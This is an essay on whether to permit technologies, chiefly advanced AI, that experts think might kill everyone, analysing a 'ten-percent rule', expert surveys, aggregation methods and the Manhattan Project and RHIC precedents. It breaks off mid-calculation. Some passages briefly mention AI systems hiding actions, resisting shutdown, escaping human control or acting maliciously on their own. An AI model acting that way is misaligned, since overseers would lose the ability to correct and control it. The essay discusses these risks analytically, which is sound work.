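# Deciding whether to allow a technology that may kill everyone: the ten-percent rule and the objections to it

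## The ten-percent rule and the rules it collides with

The ten-percent rule is a rule of thumb from Anna Salamon's *Ethical Design Patterns* (2025), an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, where Salamon calls it Heuristic C. It says that if most experts think a technology has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone, "we probably shouldn't let companies build it." Salamon had advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in mind, and most of the debate concerns AI, but the problem is older. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, Manhattan Project physicists could not fully rule out that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, and the project went ahead, as the mathematician Olle Häggström recounts in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025).

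Salamon finds the rule close to obvious, but she struggles to fully support it because "wait, but …" objections get in the way. She also thinks it would be hard to get a consensus for it at present.

A heuristic is a shortcut for making decisions that relies on a few facts and ignores the rest. One of Salamon's examples is "Don't drink and drive." A person who follows it hands over the keys after drinking, without estimating the odds of a crash. In *Homo Heuristicus*, the psychologists Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue that a mind can cope with uncertainty better by ignoring some of the available information than by trying to use all of it. Salamon's heuristic is also a threshold rule, which forbids an action once the probability of a named harm passes a fixed number.

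### What the wording covers

Salamon's rule applies the 10% limit to "something", which could mean a single AI model, a company's whole line of models, or the entire effort to build advanced AI. Häggström shows why the choice matters, using a limit of 2%. If that risk is acceptable for one release, it is presumably acceptable for the next one and for every competitor's, and after a few dozen releases humanity is more likely extinct than alive. At 10%, this takes only seven releases. If each carries an independent 10% risk, the chance of surviving all seven is 0.9^7, or about 48%. None of the seven would break the rule, which excludes only risks above 10%.

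"Killing everyone" is narrower than the harm that much of the literature discusses. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome, or existential catastrophe, would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A future in which a few million people survive forever under the control of machines could be an existential catastrophe, even though not everyone would be dead. An expert might therefore put existential catastrophe at 15% but extinction at 8%, and so would not count towards the rule's majority.

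As worded, the rule also excludes disasters that would not kill everyone, so a device certain to kill half of humanity would not meet the condition. One reader of Salamon's essay suggested that the rule applied to cigarettes, leaded gasoline and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Read literally, it does not apply to cigarettes, which kill a great many people but would never kill everyone. Another reader preferred a rule against letting companies cause "minor risks of major harms", which would cover far more products and has no numerical threshold.

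Because the rule refers to "most experts", it depends on a count of experts rather than their average estimate, and the two can give different results. If 51 of 100 experts put the risk at 11% and the other 49 put it at zero, the rule applies even though the average is below 6%. If 49 experts say 90% and 51 say 5%, the rule does not apply, even though the average is about 47%. Salamon does not say who counts as an expert. Elsewhere in the essay she treats it as plainly true that "many" top researchers and industry leaders give double-digit chances of human extinction from AI, but that does not show that most experts do.

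The word "probably" in Salamon's rule leaves room for exceptions. Scott Alexander's *What Deontological Bars?*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses rules that have none, called "deontological bars." People who accept such bars try to do whatever improves the world unless it breaks one of them. They would not assassinate even a very bad elected leader, for example, partly because far more people believe they can foresee the good results of an assassination than actually can. In a different case, Alexander imagines a blogger who loses readers to rivals who spread misinformation, and wonders how large the loss would have to be before the blogger could do the same. He doubts that an act really switches from barred to permitted at some particular number. It would be just as odd if a technology were fine at a 9.9% risk and intolerable at 10.1%, and because Salamon's rule says "probably," it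 doesn't require such a sharp cutoff.

A reader of Salamon's essay complained that the word "we" has no clear referent. Most people have no way to act on a sentence about what "we" should not let companies do, unlike "Friends don't let friends drive drunk", which a guest at a party can follow. Salamon conceded part of this, but answered that some heuristics, like the checksums computers use to detect damaged files, reveal that something is wrong without showing how to fix it.

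The rest of the phrase, "let companies build it", implies that somebody has the power to refuse. It mentions only companies, so a government laboratory or an army could build the same device without breaking the rule as written. Häggström's article is about whether an AI company may release a finished model, whereas Salamon's rule would apply earlier, before the model was built. Experts would therefore have to judge the danger of something that did not yet exist.

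### Risks below the line

The rule gives a hedged answer when the risk is above 10%. It gives no answer below 10%, so it does not make a 9% risk acceptable. Häggström begins with a taxi approaching a drawbridge that is starting to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car, including the passenger's two closest relatives. Häggström assumes that a sane passenger would decline, though the risk is less than a tenth of what would trigger Salamon's rule.

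He then asks about a one-in-a-million chance that a new AI model kills all 8 billion people on Earth. The expected deaths, which are the number of people who would die multiplied by the probability that they do, come to 8,000. They rise to 80 million at a risk of 1% and 800 million at 10%. Häggström thinks the figure of 8,000 deserves very serious weight, but he does not let it settle the matter alone, because decision theorists still disagree about how to treat a tiny probability of a gigantic loss. That worry is much weaker at 10%, a larger risk than many people would accept in an operation they did not need.

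### The rules people fear for

Salamon's guess is that people hesitate over the ten-percent rule because they hold other rules too. They worry that hers will gather political momentum and then trample something else they care about. She lists five such rules, and she has heard people she respects argue against Heuristic C on behalf of some of them. (Heuristics A and B belong to an earlier example in the essay, and there is no G.)

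- Heuristic D: do not seek central or governmental control of technology or scientific research, since this could enable totalitarianism and other abuses.
- Heuristic E: be on the side of progress, which means people getting things they want, doing business, learning and becoming more capable.
- Heuristic F, the benefit rule: give "serious positive consideration" to any technology that many people believe might save billions of lives.
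- Heuristic H: do not try to control the whole universe yourself, but team up with others, share the gains and make an ally of their freedom.
- Heuristic I: if you meet an unfamiliar intelligence that is not immediately dangerous, such as today's language models, get to know it in a friendly way where you safely can, and do not simply fear it and keep it at a distance.

The benefit rule collides with the ten-percent rule most directly, because the same technology can meet the conditions of both. Salamon's rule does not mention benefits, so a new flavour of soft drink and a cure for ageing would get the same treatment if each had an 11% chance of killing everyone. Heuristic D applies at the next step, when somebody has to hold the power to refuse. Heuristic I matters only where the dangerous thing might have a mind, so it applies to AI but not to, say, a particle collider. Salamon would bet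 "at decent odds" that these conflicts are avoidable and that people can find bridging rules for deciding what to do when nobody can follow two valued rules at once.

Some of Salamon's readers explained the hesitation differently. One pointed out that societies turned against cigarettes, leaded gasoline and ozone-destroying chemicals only after huge and visible damage, and doubted that better-crafted rules would have sped this up. Salamon replied that Heuristic C conflicts with other rules in a way the ozone campaign did not. If the reader is right, the ten-percent rule is in a worse position than any of those campaigns, because nobody would survive to learn from the damage. Another thought the main obstacle was a reluctance to base policy on a purely theoretical argument about a wholly new kind of threat. A third found it hard to imagine the world of 2040 if people had stopped building advanced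 AI, and so felt the rule less strongly than a rule about drunk driving. These explanations are compatible with Salamon's, and nobody in the exchange offered evidence for choosing between them.

### Expected value

The usual alternative to a fixed rule is to calculate. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, tells a person to list the possible outcomes of each act, give each outcome a number for how good it is (its utility), multiply that number by the outcome's probability, and add up the results:

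EU(A) = Σ P(o, given A) × U(o)

Here A is the act, o stands for each possible outcome, and the sum runs over all of them. The best act has the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 60%. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella scores 5. Leaving it at home scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

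The encyclopedia then changes the utilities but keeps their order. Carrying the umbrella is now worth 4, getting wet 2 and walking free 8. Leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 4.4, which is higher than the 4 for taking it, so the advice is reversed. Similarly, with a dangerous technology, two people may agree that extinction is the worst outcome and a cure for most diseases is the best, yet reach opposite decisions because they disagree about how much worse extinction is than carrying on as before. Counting expected deaths is a simple version of this method that treats every death as an equal loss.

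Expected utility theorists often treat a probability as a degree of belief, meaning how confident someone is. An expert who puts the chance of extinction at 12% is stating a probability of this kind. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from a long record of past fires, but there is no record of past human extinctions to count.

### Whose lives count

How bad extinction is depends on whose lives count. On the person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist now should matter to the choice. On the impersonal view, the lives of people who might exist later also count in full. Bostrom argued in a 2003 article that if nobody then alive would live to see humanity spread into space, sudden extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each of the roughly six billion existing people. On the first view, he called this a large disaster, but broadly the same size as world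 poverty, hunger and disease. On the impersonal view, extinction also prevents every worthwhile life that would have followed, which is a vastly greater loss.

The two views also differ on speed. Bostrom argues that someone who counts all possible lives should choose safety whenever safety and speed conflict. Someone who counts only existing people has to weigh the risk that those people die in a catastrophe against the risk that they die of old age before the new technology arrives.

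More than twenty years later, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considered the person-affecting side of the question for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He acknowledges that it can seem wildly irresponsible to expose the whole species to "even a 1-in-10 chance of annihilation". But he rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Without superintelligence, he notes, 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes.

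The main difference between Häggström's taxi and Bostrom's operating table is that a passenger who declines loses five minutes, while a patient who declines can expect to live for several more months. Much of the disagreement over the ten-percent rule is about which case is closer to humanity's situation, and the answer may vary by technology.

### An example, and the questions it raises

In a hypothetical world of 8 billion people, a company wants to build a technology that will prevent 30 million deaths a year if it works. Most experts put the chance that it kills everyone at 12%. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, so the technology would prevent roughly half of all deaths.

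Whoever has to decide whether the company may go ahead needs to answer several questions, and it makes sense to take them in this order:

1. Do most experts really put the risk above 10%, and how much trust do their numbers deserve?
2. Is 10% the right place for the line, given the limits people have used for earlier technologies?
3. Should a fixed line decide the matter, or should someone weigh the risks and benefits of each case?
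4. If benefits count, how many lives could the technology save, and how much risk of extinction are those lives worth?
5. How much weight should future generations get, and what dangers would humanity face if it never built the technology?
6. Who may accept the risk on behalf of everyone else?
7. Who would enforce a ban, and what would it cost in freedom and progress if rival developers carried on regardless?

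## Checking whether experts put the risk above ten percent

Most AI researchers who have given a number in surveys put the risk at 10% or lower. Most of a much smaller group of AI safety leaders put it above 10%, but their estimates include some outcomes in which people survive. Neither result quite tests the ten-percent rule, because the survey questions differ from the question the rule depends on.

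### Asking the right question

Applying the rule requires estimating something like the chance that the technology will kill everyone if companies build it and nobody stops them.

A regulator deciding whether to let companies build superintelligence needs the chance that it kills everyone if somebody builds it. Suppose an expert sees a 50% chance that somebody builds it this century, and a 16% chance that it kills everyone if somebody does. The overall chance is 0.5 × 16% = 8%, which is below the ten-percent line, but the regulator needs the 16%. Overall chances can also mislead because some experts may give a low number in the expectation that governments will step in before the danger grows too great. If a government then treated that number as a reason not to step in, the number would no longer be justified.

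The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives an idea of how much the condition can matter. The institute runs a standing panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. In May and June 2026, experts on the panel estimated the chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even the higher figure does not satisfy the rule, because a median of 10% means that no more than half of the experts went above 10%, and because the harm is far smaller than extinction. Some of the forecasters also expected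 smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before such a catastrophe could happen, so they were already assuming some government action.

The period an estimate covers also matters. A 10% risk per decade, continued at the same rate, comes to 65% over a century, while a 10% risk spread evenly over a century is only about 1% per decade. Two experts who both say "10%" may therefore disagree by a factor of ten about the next ten years. Salamon's rule has no time limit, so it most naturally refers to the chance that the technology ever kills everyone. An estimate for any fixed period is a minimum for that chance.

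Many surveys combine extinction with "disempowerment", a permanent loss of human control over the future. The rule doesn't cover disempowerment because people could survive it.

The combined figure cannot be lower than the figure for extinction alone, so if fewer than half of a group put the combined harm above 10%, fewer than half put extinction above 10%. But even if more than half put the combined harm above 10%, fewer than half may put extinction that high.

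Figures for smaller harms are easier to misread. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts, surveyed in late 2025, put the chance of "catastrophic outcomes" within five years above 10% for 18 of 24 AI risks if business went on as usual. A catastrophe in that study could mean a million deaths (about one in 8,000 people worldwide) or $100 billion in losses.

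### Combining the answers

Suppose ten experts answer the right question, and put the risk at 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 80%. There are several reasonable ways to combine their answers:

| Method | Result | Above 10%? |
|---|---|---|
| Count the experts above 10% | 3 of 10 | No majority |
| Median (the middle of the ranked answers) | 5% | No |
| Mean (the sum divided by ten) | 17.4% | Yes |
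| Geometric mean of odds | 5.3% | No |

Salamon's wording requires counting the experts who put the risk above 10%. If the median estimate is below 10%, a majority of experts cannot have put it that high.

The mean is so much higher because the expert at 80% contributes almost half of the total. If that expert switched to 5%, the mean would drop to 9.9% and the verdict would change, but the median would stay the same.

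The last method works with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

oᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × o₁₀)^(1/10)

p = O / (1 + O)

Here pᵢ is expert i's probability, and O is the combined odds. For the ten experts, O is about 0.056, or a probability of 5.3%. This method is sensitive to very low answers. If the most confident optimist said 0.0001% instead of 0.1%, the result would fall to 2.7%, while the mean would hardly move. Real surveys include answers of both 0% and 100%. A single 0% makes the whole result zero, and a 0% together with a 100% leaves it undefined.

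None of these methods is correct for every purpose. Somebody who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, and who wants to calculate expected deaths, should use the mean. With 8 billion people, it gives about 1.4 billion expected deaths, against roughly 430 million from the geometric mean of odds. The geometric mean handles new evidence consistently, because a discovery that halves every expert's odds also halves the combined odds. The count ignores how far above 10% an expert's estimate is, so an expert who moves from 20% to 80% does not change it. But a few people with extreme views cannot swing it, which is an advantage when a ban depends on the result.

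All four methods assume that the experts formed their estimates independently, which they may not have. In an extreme case, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI language models a survey question about extinction or disempowerment for *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models mostly repeat what people have written, including published polls of experts, so their close agreement adds very little evidence. The same problem exists in a milder form when human experts have read the same few essays.

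### What AI researchers answered

Kauk's question came from a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Its 2,778 respondents had all published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals, and it was the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. Respondents received one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Nearly all of them also answered a fourth question, for which they had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

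| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, caused by human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same as the first, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects, such as extinction, if such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

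Only the 51% looks like a majority, but it does not count as one under Salamon's rule, which requires more than 10%. Grace and colleagues describe it in one place as the share giving a "greater than" 10% chance and elsewhere as the share giving "at least" 10%. The second description must be right, because the median would have been above 10% if 51% of people had answered above 10%, and it was not. The 51% must therefore include people who answered exactly 10%. None of the four wordings produced a majority above 10%, and all four cover a wider harm than extinction.

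It is also odd that the answers in the second row are higher than those in the first, since losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could end humanity. Different people answered the two versions of the question, so some of the gap may be chance, but the wording probably accounts for some of it.

The choice of method matters here as much as it did for the ten invented experts. On the first question, the AI researchers' median answer was 5%, but their mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Because the median is below ten percent and the mean is above it, a campaigner and an opponent could each truthfully cite the same answers to support their side.

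These answers are three years old, and the respondents expected AI to progress more slowly than it has. They thought it would write a best-selling novel 20 years before it solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the field's most famous, as the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) recounts in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*. Since the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel think faster progress brings more danger, the 2023 respondents might well give higher numbers today. But there is some evidence against this guess. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers saw an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, yet the share giving at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes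 fell from 48% to 38%.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 but had not yet released the results in October 2025, according to its *FAQ* on methods, by Katja Grace.

### Other experts

An earlier forecasting tournament, run by Karger and colleagues in 2022, asked about extinction alone, not disempowerment. Grace and colleagues report that the median chance given for AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts, 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risks, 4.75% among specialists in existential risk, and 0.38% among superforecasters, who are people with a strong record of predicting ordinary events. None of these groups had a majority who put the chance above 10%. But the specialists in AI and other risks gave a median chance of 12% to an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, so a ten-percent rule about that harm would have applied in 2022.

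The people who most clearly put the risk above 10% are those who work on it. In February 2026, before a summit on existential risk, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%, and three-quarters of them gave about 14% or more. But the question included causes other than AI and let each person define disempowerment. One respondent put extinction itself below 10%, and another thought full extinction was fairly hard to cause. The answers therefore do not show that most of the 59 would put literal extinction from AI above 10%. The respondents had also already decided that these risks were worth devoting their careers to.

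*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of AI experts, but the results do not show whether most of them put the risk above 10%. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading AI conference, and received 111 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale. Of these respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Someone who put the risk at 2% and someone who put it at 40% could both agree that researchers should be concerned.

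A team at University College London (UCL) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam, a member of the team, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only about 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. Karanam reads this as a corrective to media hype about extinction, and it is good evidence that most researchers don't think of extinction first. But it is weak evidence about probability, since a person can believe that AI has a 15% chance of killing everyone in 50 years and still worry most about the fake news it is producing now. The team did not ask for a number, so the survey can't establish whether most researchers put the risk above 10%.

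The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports a survey of 111 American national security practitioners, including officials and soldiers, conducted between April and July 2026. Only 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing 10 million people or more by 2050, so most were well below 10% even for this much smaller harm. Yet of those who also said how much risk was acceptable, 61% put the risk at or above that level. The institute's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), defines the acceptable level as the risk they would accept while continuing to push for American leadership in AI. At least some of them must therefore have limits far stricter than Salamon's.

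Whether the rule's condition holds for AI therefore depends heavily on who counts as an expert. One argument for giving more weight to people who have studied the danger is that people unfamiliar with it are poor judges of how likely it is. Field found that the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on.

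But concern may also cause the familiarity, since people who worry about a danger go and read about it. Persuasion also plays a part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people at a Harvard talk on Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The audience's median estimate was about 50% before the talk and about 70% an hour later. Of the 15 people who had known little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. These were self-selected members of the public, and 10 experts are too few to prove anything, but an hour of argument raised the newcomers' estimates considerably. If reading about AI risk has a similar effect, then the estimates of a panel of the best-read people partly reflect the persuasive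 effect of what they have read.

### What the laboratories' own staff say

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned with a public post accusing the leading AI laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Hubinger added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, gave no number but expected people to lose control permanently if they built superintelligence without better ways of making an AI system's aims match human ones. Christiano wrote that "most people could die" in that case.

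Hubinger's is one of the few prominent estimates that fit the rule closely, since it concerns extinction and is above 10%. Some other estimates are for catastrophes that could leave billions of people alive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's estimate of a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic", and an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 10–25% chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale ...". The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of extinction at 10–20%, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* also quotes him as saying that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

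That article also lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, and Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, who thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Such a list isn't a representative survey, because journalists choose the names and the most striking numbers get repeated. But it does show that some of the people building the technology believe it may kill everyone, which an outsider might reasonably have doubted.

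Axios notes that inside a laboratory, a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. This is a problem for a rule with a 10% threshold. If people who mean "I have no idea, but I can't rule it out" tend to write down 10%, answers will cluster there, and whether someone writes 10 or 11 will reveal very little about the danger. Still, such uncertainty is less comforting for the companies than it may sound. An engineer who could not rule out that a new aircraft would kill everyone on board would not be allowed to fly passengers in it, even if they refused to give a number.

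### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Forecasters have no past extinctions to count and, unlike astronomers predicting asteroid strikes, no well-tested theory to calculate from. They must rely on personal judgement, and nobody can check their record on an event that has never happened. Narayanan does not object to forecasting in general. He co-wrote Murphy and colleagues' white paper on the expert panel, which aims to collect precise forecasts that later events can prove wrong.

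The surveys provide evidence for this objection. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The two questions are nearly the same, but the combined forecasts gave an even chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Karger and colleagues found that college graduates' estimates of extinction risk from AI were almost a million times lower when the question included examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X".

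AI Impacts answers the last point. As far as Grace knows, the effect has turned up only once, and in people who were not AI researchers. Someone whose real guess was one in a million would probably type 0% or 1%, so it is hard to see why they would type 5%. Respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI also gave numbers similar to or somewhat higher than the rest. If people who thought more about the risk realized it was tiny, this group should have given much lower numbers.

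Grace's broader reply is that guessing is unavoidable. A government that lets companies go ahead is also relying on a guess about the danger, without writing it down. The average of many poor guesses is sometimes quite accurate, although Grace and colleagues leave open whether that is true here.

Her reply supports caution in general better than it supports a rule with an exact line. Grace herself recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates and responding with urgent, more careful analysis instead of acting on the exact numbers. With a median of 5% and a line at 10%, an error by a factor of two changes the verdict, and errors of that size would be unsurprising. Calculated risks have a related weakness, since the calculation may be wrong. But unreliable numbers can be too low as easily as too high, so a company cannot cite the same surveys as proof that its product is safe enough.

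### Do selection and framing inflate them?

Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for its 2023 survey took part. Critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to respond, and some explained why to Scientific American for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many were written from the perspective of "AI-doomers". Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist, pointed out that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Others noted that some of AI Impacts' funders promote concern about existential risk.

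AI Impacts replies that its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that it paid people to take part, and that 95% of those who answered a first question finished the survey. Its best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, so people already worried about AI cannot be the source of that figure. Some bias surely remains. For instance, researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond and gave higher risks, which would make the published numbers slightly too low.

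Dietterich also objected that some questions told people to assume that machines able to outperform humans at every task will exist, an assumption not every researcher accepts. This is a fair complaint about the headlines, but the assumption makes the questions more useful for the ten-percent rule, because the rule concerns what happens if somebody builds such machines.

If the critics are right that the numbers are inflated, AI researchers are even further from meeting the rule's condition than the survey suggests. The objection is stronger against the February 2026 figures, because the organisers chose whom to invite.

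### Is the argument too theoretical?

One of Salamon's readers suspected that people dislike basing policy on a purely theoretical argument about a new kind of threat. Some researchers defend that reluctance. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a paper from the UCL survey, O'Donovan and colleagues (2026) call on policymakers to work on risks "already of clear public concern" instead of speculating about future ones. The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven regretted taking part in the AI Impacts survey and complained that its questions about extinction didn't specify a mechanism.

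Klainerman disputes the most commonly cited mechanism, in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself until humans lose control of the process. He accepts that existing systems can improve parts of their own machinery, but says they do so under human direction. He compares this to research on the origin of life, where researchers have made many of a cell's components but still cannot assemble a living cell.

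An obvious reply is that nobody can wait to experience extinction, so requiring past cases would rule out action against any threat of it, however strong the reasoning, though the theory behind the threat must still be sound. Klainerman's argument also does not rule out other routes to extinction. Axios describes one in which people use AI to make biological weapons, which does not require a machine that redesigns itself.

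Parts of the theory can also be tested. To escape human control, an AI system would have to plan over long periods, hide its actions, get into real-world systems and resist being shut down, and researchers can look for each of these abilities. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, although AI agents had by then acted maliciously on their own in a few cases. Experts can use such results to revise their estimates. Dietterich doubts that most survey respondents carry out a careful risk analysis, and he would rather fund research to assess each risk and benefit. A regulator applying the ten-percent rule could likewise require experts to state how the technology would kill everyone and which test results would change their estimates.

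## Choosing the threshold: numbers used for earlier technologies

In *Ethical Design Patterns*, Salamon gives no argument for setting the threshold at 10%, though the choice of threshold can determine whether a technology is allowed. For example, the median answers in the 2023 survey of AI researchers were above 1% but not above 10%.

Scientists have worried a few times before that their work might end the world, and some of them said how much risk they would accept. The limits they gave were all below 10%, usually by a factor of thousands or more.

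### The bomb and the atmosphere

Some Manhattan Project physicists feared that the heat of an atomic explosion would start a nuclear fusion reaction in the air's nitrogen that would spread around the planet. No experiment could safely settle the question, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller worked through the physics on paper. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect such a reaction to spread, but acknowledged a "distant probability" that it might be more complicated than they had assumed, and wanted more research.

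The only known risk limit from the Manhattan Project comes from Arthur Compton, who led its Metallurgical Laboratory. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *American Weekly*. By her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. She wrote that the calculated chance was slightly lower, and the work continued.

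Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, rejected this account. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes his 1976 statement that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." The physicist Adrian Kent asked Bethe about Compton's number through an intermediary in 2000. Kent reports in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that Bethe thought the number far too large and suggested Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Kent adds that nobody could have derived any probability from the analysis by Konopinski and his colleagues. But Compton lived for three more years after the interview and, as far as Kent knows, never corrected it, so Kent infers that Compton probably did give the number.

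If he did, the number is poor evidence of the danger but reasonable evidence of what one senior scientist would tolerate. In a world of 2.3 billion people, a risk of three in a million means about 7,000 expected deaths. Compton accepted this risk during a war against Nazi Germany, yet he told Buck that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Germany surrendered two months before the first test, which removed that reason for taking the risk. The ten-percent line is about 33,000 times his limit. A few scientists and officials made the decision in secret, and the public learned of the risk only years later.

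### The colliders

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine that smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. After press reports that it might destroy the planet, the laboratory's director asked a committee of physicists to assess the danger. Their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues), covers several possible disasters but is mostly about "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter containing a type of quark that ordinary atoms lack. A strangelet with a negative charge might attract nearby nuclei and convert them into more strange matter until it had consumed the Earth.

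Jaffe and colleagues argue that this would require four unlikely things to be true at once, including that strangelets have a negative charge, which theory strongly suggests they would not. They also point out that fast iron nuclei from space have struck iron nuclei on the Moon's surface about 10^28 times in 5 billion years without destroying it. From such evidence, physicists can calculate an upper bound, the highest risk compatible with the Moon's survival. For RHIC's planned ten years, the bounds ran from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on the assumptions. A group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, calculated a bound of 2 in 100 million from the rate at which stars explode, and called it "a safe and stringent upper bound".

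In a 2004 article in Risk Analysis, Kent multiplies these bounds by the world population at the time, 6 billion. The CERN bound allows up to 120 expected deaths, and the weakest of the Brookhaven bounds allows up to 60,000. Kent argues that no government would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 members of the public, say through a radiation leak, whatever physicists might learn. He reasons that people are normally averse to risk, which is why they buy insurance, so a small chance of killing everyone should seem at least as bad as the certainty of killing the expected number. Alvaro de Rujula, the head of the CERN panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the global population.

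Kent also found a plain mistake in the CERN group's claim that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. A risk of 2 in 100 million per decade, repeated for that long, gives about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

The physicists can fairly answer part of this by pointing out that an upper bound is not an estimate and that the true risk could be zero, as Kent accepts. Jaffe and colleagues relied mainly on theory, which they thought excluded a disaster "beyond any reasonable level of concern". Kent's narrower complaint is that the first version of the Brookhaven report also presented the bounds as reassuring on their own, and described even a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After he objected, the committee removed the phrase and stated that it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent understands that the US government had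 by then authorised the machine, partly on the basis of the first version.

Nobody involved had set a limit in advance. Kent wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to help agree on one well before anybody proposed to run it, and he derived two candidates himself. British guidance on radioactive waste required the yearly risk of serious harm to the most exposed people to be below 1 in 100,000, and told operators to keep reducing it until it was below 1 in a million. An accident at such a site would typically kill fewer than ten people. Taking five deaths as typical, Kent reasoned as follows:

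1. A yearly risk of 1 in a million of killing 5 people is 0.000005 expected deaths a year.
2. Dividing by 6 billion people gives the yearly risk of extinction with the same expected deaths, which is roughly 10^-15, or one in a million billion.
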